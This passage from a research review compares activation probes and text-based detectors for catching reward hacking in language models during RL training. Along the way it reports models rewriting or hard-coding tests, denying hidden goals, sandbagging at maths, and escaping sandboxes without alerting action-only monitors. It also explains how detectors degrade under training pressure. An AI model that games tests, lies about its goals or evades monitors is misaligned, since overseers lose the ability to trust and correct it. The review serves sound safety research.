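Each penalised run produced about 51,200 answers, including at most 3 successful hacks and 10 attempts. Nearly every answer was honest, so an accuracy of 80% means that the probe flagged about 20% of honest answers, four times the rate its threshold was set to give. The fall from an AUROC of 0.99 to an accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't show that the probe had stopped recognising hacks, because there were hardly any to recognise.

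False alarms and misses have very different effects in training. For comparison, the researchers also based the penalty on the true labels with errors added, so that it was 90% accurate. Hacking averaged 15% over these runs, because one of them learned to hack. An answer that passed the tests earned 3.5 points, and a hack that the penalty caught earned 0.5. If the penalty misses one hack in ten, a hack earns on average

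$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest answer that fails the tests gets a reward of 0.5, so hacking still gets a higher reward than failing honestly. A false alarm reduces the reward for honest answers, which can slow learning but doesn't increase the reward for hacking.

Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between start and end in the runs that ended in hacking. This figure includes runs monitored by a language model as well as by the probe. In the other runs, accuracy fell slightly or rose. There were too few runs to be sure the pattern is real, but it has two plausible explanations.

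One possible explanation is that the model adapted to the detector. Training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because it reinforces the hacks the detector misses.

The other explanation is that learning to hack changed what the model represents as deceptive. Other researchers tested this on models trained in the same kind of environment, using a 20-question quiz about whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable. The original model gave 6 answers that endorsed overriding, a model trained without a probe gave 10, and a model trained against a probe gave 14. If a model no longer represents hacking as deceptive, a probe for deception will give hacking lower scores even if nothing rewarded the model for avoiding the probe.

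The same researchers then fine-tuned the original model, without using a probe, on answers from models that had been trained against one. Its quiz result rose to 12, and the probe's scores shifted about as much as they had in reinforcement learning. The probe had influenced which answers those models gave, so this test isn't decisive. A cleaner test used hacks that the original model had written on request, with no reinforcement learning or probe at any stage. The quiz result rose to 10, and the probe's scores shifted about half as much. A change in how the model views hacking could explain a good part of the fall, and adaptation to the detector may explain some of the rest.

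### A direction taken from sentences about gaming a metric

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) computed a "shortcut" direction from sentences about ordinary situations, with no training on code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, 60 to compute the direction and 20 to check it. In one pair, both sentences mention a metric that counts closed support tickets, but the first speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything, and the second plans to fix the problem. The direction is the difference between the mean activations at the last token for the two kinds of sentence. Wu and Tang used the same method to build directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

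They then trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and let the models rewrite the tests. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its answers to test problems and Llama in 78.9%. The average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate, but stayed flat when the models trained without access to the tests. The shortcut direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.970, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57. Scores on the deception direction rose only slightly, and scores for evaluation awareness barely changed in Llama.

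This is the best evidence so far that a direction can transfer from plain language to code. The transfer is less surprising, though, because the sentences explicitly state an intention to game a metric. The hacks were also all of one type, and Wu and Tang don't report AUROCs within problems. They also don't make clear which tokens they scored. One passage refers to the last token of the prompt, where every answer to the same problem would have the same activation.

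When Wu and Tang recomputed each direction from the trained models, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99, so training hardly changed how the models represent the sentences. This similarity doesn't show whether hacks in code still line up with the direction, which the 0.970 measures.

The models in those tests weren't penalized for a high shortcut score. Wu and Tang also used the score to reduce the reward for suspected hacks, which lowered the hacking rate to 24.9% in Phi and 15.1% in Llama. The direction evidently remained somewhat useful when training penalized high scores, but they don't report how well it separated the remaining hacks from honest answers.

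### HackTrace's detectors on a changing model

Jiang and colleagues did measure this. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on read-only problems, using the prompt that permits shortcuts, and gave each attempt the reward

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where *R* is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A judge model labelled the attempts that passed. Without a penalty, between 82% and 91% of passing solutions were cheats. With the activation detectors and λ at 2 or 10, the share was between 1% and 5%.

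The table shows how well each detector ranked the passing attempts of the model trained against it, with λ = 10.

| Detector used for the penalty | AUROC, steps 61–120 | Steps 121–240 | Steps 241–360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, top-8 pooling | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Honesty probe on the final files | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Word frequencies in the final files | 0.68 | 0.14 | not tested |
| 22 features of the final files | 1.00 | 0.98 | not tested |

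The activation detector started at 0.999, so it lost some accuracy but stayed useful. The dip to 0.89 may be noise, because successful penalties leave few cheats to measure. The figure for steps 61 to 120 is based on 36 cheats, and its confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.00. The result is firmer for a larger model, Qwen3-14B, where a detector trained on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.993 over 120 steps, on 2,488 passing attempts that included 174 shortcuts.

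False alarms were also rare. Late in training, the attention detector gave a score of 0.5 or more to only 0.1% to 0.3% of honest passing solutions, whereas the Qwen3-4B probe flagged roughly 20%. This is probably partly because HackTrace's detectors were trained on tens of thousands of attempts by the same model at the same kind of task, so only the model's training had changed.

Jiang and colleagues also replayed 319 saved attempts through the original model and 71 trained versions, so that only the weights differed. For each model, they used the vocabulary scores described earlier to measure the typical difference between cheating and honest attempts. Over the code tokens, the trained models' differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original model's. At the last token of the honesty question, the average similarity was 0.61. Part of this gap may arise because the first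 figure is averaged over hundreds of tokens, while the second uses one.

A model can keep cheating even when its detector works, if the penalty is too small to remove the advantage of cheating. In runs with λ = 0.5 and some problems whose tests contradicted the task, 95% of passing solutions between steps 140 and 240 were cheats, although the detector's AUROC was 1.00. Earlier in these runs, the detector gave a typical cheat a score of 0.88, which left it a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while a failed attempt received about −0.08.

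### A minimal set of shift tests

Each test below starts with the detector and threshold frozen. The team then measures recall and the false positive rate as well as AUROC.

- **Leave out a family of hacks.** Remove one kind from training together with its close relatives, such as hard-coding and special-casing, and test on what was removed. Repeat for each family, with at least two pooling methods.
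- **Change the task.** Use a benchmark with different prompts and files, and take hacks and honest answers from the same version of the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers a way to add exploits to existing environments so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent used them, which avoids relying on a judge's labels.
- **Change what the agent can do.** Include steps where a hack is available and the agent declines it, and steps where no hack is possible. Score each adapter or model version separately.
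- **Follow the model through training.** At regular checkpoints, label a random sample of new attempts, including ones that the detector didn't flag. Replay a fixed set of old transcripts at the same checkpoints to see how much of any change comes from the weights.
- **Compare with a refitted probe.** If the frozen detector fails, train a new one on part of the new data and test it on the rest. A good result means that the activations still separate the classes and the old direction or threshold is out of date.

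A team that plans to use the detector in training also needs to compare a run where the detector's score affects the reward with one where the score is only recorded. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses probes trained both inside and outside the task's domain, and usually sets their thresholds for 5% false positives on held-out data. The Qwen3-4B probe started from the same 5% target, so the team needs to measure the false positive rate again during training.

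## Comparing the detector with reading the output

Even an activation detector that works on new hacks and a changing model is unnecessary if reading the output catches the same hacks. It should therefore have to beat the best detector that uses only text and takes little compute. This text-based detector can be anything from a search for a known string to another language model. For a fair comparison, both detectors need the same labelled examples, the same split by problem and the same method of setting a threshold.

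### Text-based detectors on HackTrace

Jiang and colleagues compared their activation detectors with several that use only the agent's final files. One is a logistic regression on 22 features. Fifteen describe changes to the test file, such as how many of the original test cases are missing. The other seven describe the solution, such as how many of the visible tests' expected outputs appear in it and whether it reads any input.

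Another detector counts words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rare ones. A third is CodeBERT, a small language model for code, fine-tuned on the same labels. For the last detector, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B, without training it on the labels, whether the submission took a shortcut. The score was how much more likely the model was to answer "Yes" than "No".

The scores in the table are AUROCs within the same programming problem.

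| Detector | All test problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 ms |
| Word counts | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.75 ms |
| Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 11.3 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, asked directly | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 ms |
| Activations, top-8 pooling | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 ms |
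| Activations plus the 22 features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 ms |
| Activations from rereading the final files | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 31.6 ms |

Activations alone beat the 22 features by 0.002 (confidence interval −0.005 to +0.009). The features did better on editable tests and the activations on read-only tests, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. On editable tests, the features caught 93% of hacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 71% for activations.

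The comparison somewhat favours the features, because 15 of them come from an automatic comparison of test files that the judge also received when labelling the data. However, an even simpler detector, which only checks whether the agent changed the test file, scored 0.920 on editable tests.

The best evidence for activations is that adding them to the features cut the share of hacks missed, at a 1% false positive rate, from about a quarter to less than 1%.

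However, a combination of text-based detectors might have done nearly as well. The 22 features are best on editable tests, where Qwen3-8B does badly when asked directly, and Qwen3-8B is best on read-only tests, where the features are weaker. A team knows in advance whether its agent can edit the tests, so it could use the features in one case and Qwen3-8B in the other. With 155 editable-test problems and 84 read-only ones, the average AUROC would be

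$$\frac{155 \times 0.991 + 84 \times 0.995}{239} = 0.992$$

This score is higher than the one for activations alone and only 0.005 below the one for the combination. It is slightly optimistic because the detectors were chosen using the test scores.

### Whether the evidence is in the text

For the last row of the table, Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the original prompt and the finished files, then trained probes on its activations. The probes scored 0.998, even though these activations depend only on text that anyone could read. The text therefore contains nearly all the evidence needed to detect HackTrace's hacks.

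The same model scored only 0.672 on editable tests when asked directly, so its activations contained information that its answers didn't reflect. Part of this gap must come from training, because the probes learned from 133,009 labelled trajectories and the model was asked directly without any examples. It would be fairer to compare the probes with Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the same labels.

HackTrace also can't show whether activations reveal hacks that a reader would miss. Its labels come mostly from GPT-5.4 reading the files and test results, so a hack that left no sign in either would count as honest. The dataset can only show how closely a detector matches a careful reader and how much compute it needs to do so.

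Activation detectors may be more useful for subtler hacks. The coding sessions that Deshpande and colleagues collected cover 54 types of hack, including one where the agent raises a time limit instead of making slow code faster. Language models had more trouble detecting hacks that depend on what the code means in context than those visible in its form. People did well on both. The evidence was in the text, but even strong language models often missed it, and a detector using 22 hand-written features would probably miss it too. A probe might help, but the study compared only people and language models reading the text.

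### What monitoring costs

The 22 features take 1.2 milliseconds on a single CPU thread, less than half the time of the top-8 detector, and they need no access to the model. Activation detectors are usually presented as needing little compute, which is true compared with running a language model over the text.

The slower detectors don't add much delay either. At 25.5 milliseconds per token, a 600-token turn takes about 15 seconds to write. Asking Qwen3-8B about the finished files adds 0.2% to that. During reinforcement learning, the activation penalty took 0.1 seconds of a training step of about 107 seconds, and a probe that first prompts the model about its honesty took 0.7 seconds.

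On a busy server, total computation matters more than delay, and these delay measurements understate it. To answer the direct question, Qwen3-8B reads 1,140 tokens on average, nearly twice as many as the agent can write in one turn. The gap in computation grows if the reader is much larger than the agent.

A team can combine the two by running a probe on every generation and having a language model read only those the probe flags. Suppose 1% of generations are hacks and the top-8 detector keeps the 98.8% recall it had on HackTrace at a 5% false positive rate. It would flag about 6% of generations, so the language model would read 94% fewer, but 1.2% of the hacks would never reach it.

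A timing table also leaves out the work of adapting a probe to a new agent. A probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, so replacing the agent usually means recording new activations and retraining the probe. A text-based detector can at least run on the new agent's output without modification.

### Detecting a hack before the turn is finished

Jiang and colleagues also applied the top-8 detector to unfinished turns, without retraining it. For comparison, they interrupted the agent at the same points and asked it about its honesty.

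| Share of the final turn written | Top-8, all problems | Top-8, editable tests | Top-8, read-only tests | Honesty probe, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 | 0.768 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 | 0.798 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 | 0.899 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.948 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

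Once the model had written three quarters of the turn, the top-8 detector had an AUROC of 0.949 and took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.902 and about 29 milliseconds for the honesty probe. The detector was far less accurate early in the turn, especially on read-only tests.

The high early scores on editable tests may partly reflect earlier turns. When the agent had written 10% of its final turn, it had completed 52% of the trajectory on average, and the earlier turns were still in its context. If it had emptied the test file in its first turn, the detector could have been responding to that edit.

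The comparison also includes no text-based detectors. The 22 features need finished files, but a word counter or a language model can work on an unfinished answer, so it is unclear whether activations give an earlier warning than the text written so far.

Early detection has little value in HackTrace because the agent's code runs only after the turn ends, so a check of the finished files could stop the same hacks before the code runs. Early detection matters more when users see the text as the model writes it, or when stopping a long turn early would save a lot of computation.

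### A planted bug that anyone can spot

A small 2026 experiment compared a probe with very simple checks of the output. A researcher used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic and planted a bug in the grader, so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it would accept 55 as well as the correct −5.

The model never found the bug by itself, so the training had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then made the hack easier to find by printing the wrong answer in the prompt as a previous attempt, showing an example that copied it, and making the expressions eight terms long. Within about five training steps, the model's hack rate rose from zero to 100%, and its accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

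| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Check whether the answer matches the printed number | 100% correct |
| Probe on the average activation over the answer | AUROC 0.998 |
| Size of the answer | AUROC 0.98 |
| Model's probability for its own output | AUROC 0.91 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | AUROC 0.565 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | AUROC 0.54 |

The probe clearly beat its shuffled-label control, but it added nothing to a string match. Classifying by the size of the answer worked almost as well, because ignoring the minus signs always makes the total larger.

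The probe performed close to chance before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful. This is partly unavoidable because the activations at the last token of the prompt are the same for every attempt at that prompt, and random sampling then determines which attempts become hacks. A probe at that point can only identify which prompts are more likely to lead to hacking.

The researcher argues that probes add little whenever a program can check the answer, because the program can also catch the hack. Disguised hacks would be harder to catch, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model already tries sometimes. To test this, the researcher changed the grader to require at least four lines of working, without checking whether they were correct. The model could have written plausible steps and then copied the wrong answer, but hacking stayed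 near zero, apart from one brief rise to 6%, and accuracy increased from 78% to 91%.

The first part of the argument is convincing for tasks like this one. If a team can compute the right answer, it should fix the grader rather than build a detector. But many graders can be hacked because nobody has an easy way to check what they are meant to measure, such as whether an essay explains its subject well.

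The second part is weaker because the experiment used one model with half a billion parameters, one artificial task and a single run of each version. Larger models sometimes disguise their hacks, as in Thaman's example of an agent that made up its evaluation results and saved an empty model file.

### When the same text can be a lie or the truth

Sometimes a reader can't tell from the text whether a model is reward hacking. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, studied this problem with lies instead. They trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. In most of the dataset, an assistant answers a question honestly or dishonestly, then says whether that answer was accurate. However, a reader can tell from these transcripts which statements are false.

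The researchers then tested the probes on lies that the transcript doesn't reveal. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned with an adapter to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. When asked about the same goal, two of these versions gave the same denial, but it was a lie from only one of them because the other didn't have that goal. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

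If both models produce the same texts equally often, a detector that reads only the text can't distinguish the lies from the honest denials. Its scores have the same distribution for both, so its AUROC is 0.5. Using a larger language model as the detector or writing a better prompt wouldn't help, because the two cases differ only in which model produced the text.

The probe may therefore have only detected which adapter was active. A second comparison makes that less likely. Within each version, the researchers compared denials of its real goal with denials of goals it didn't have, so the same adapter was active in both cases. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions. The questions differed in this comparison, so the probe could have detected their topic instead, but the first comparison used the same question for both models.

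The remaining three versions scored 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63. The lowest score was for a model trained to underperform at maths, and it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal until then. Even if that is true, a team relying on the probe without such an example would have missed the goal.

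Another version promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but not to users of the free service. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe detected 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. A probe may therefore detect a hidden goal only in situations that trigger it.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on these models. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations, so it is another baseline that an activation detector should have to beat.

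### How far FIBS bears on reward hacking

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents, which is closer to monitoring for reward hacking. Some agents were instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. On two sets of such tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a 1% false positive rate, the best probe flagged a larger share of the steps after the sabotage began than the large language model Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points.

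The text monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, while the agent's activations could reflect its instructions. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same data they used for testing, so recall at a new threshold may be lower.

Their best probes are nonlinear. One is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers, and another uses how activations vary together over the text. Averages of ordinary linear probes scored within 0.05 of the best design on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 and the best design scored 0.98. Accuracy was still improving at about 153,000 training examples. The results are therefore weak evidence that a single linear probe trained on a few hundred hacks would work well.

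The probes detect statements that the model believes are false, and many hacks don't involve such statements. An agent that writes "hardcoded to pass the tests" above a list of answers is cheating but not lying. The probes would be more useful if the agent then told the user that it had solved the problem.

A model's beliefs can also determine whether an act is a hack. Suppose two agents change the same expected value in a test and leave the same comment saying the test was wrong. One believes the comment, and the other knows the original test was right. A reader who has only the edit and the comment can't tell them apart. FIBS makes it plausible that a probe could, but none of its experiments covers this case.

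### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

The strongest text-based detectors can also read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI monitors this reasoning to detect reward hacking in its reasoning models and internal agents. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning works better than reading actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. HackTrace's text-based detectors read only the final files, and the text monitors in the FIBS comparison had no access to the reasoning. Neither study therefore shows that activation-based detectors outperform the best available text monitor.

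But written reasoning may be becoming worse evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit such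 content in ordinary use.

Monitoring only a model's actions has also become less reliable. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

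OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

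For reward hacking, this matters most when the reasoning is the main evidence. A model that silently plans a hard-coded answer still has to write it into a file, so checking the file still works. But a reader can no longer see why the model made an ambiguous change, such as the edited test value. Labelling also becomes harder, because judges and people often use the reasoning to decide what counts as a hack. This makes an activation detector more valuable, provided it is reliable.

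### When activations are worth adding

If a hack leaves a known mark, such as an edited test file or a copied answer, a team should start with a rule or small classifier that checks the files. Activations may reduce misses, as they did on HackTrace, but the team should first try combining text-based detectors. If a program can compute the right answer, activations add almost nothing to detection.

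Activations are worth trying when there is no easy way to check the output and language models that read it miss many hacks, as in long coding sessions. They are also worth trying when someone has to act before the output is complete, or when having a large model read every transcript would cost too much. Their advantage is clearest when the same text could be honest or dishonest, although the model's output probabilities may be just as informative.

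The most informative comparison is between the best text-based detector alone and the same detector with activations added, with both set to the same false positive rate. A person can then examine the generations that only the second detector flags. If the original labels came from reading the text, some flagged generations that count as false positives could be real hacks, and the reviewer will need other evidence, such as command logs or hidden tests, to identify them.
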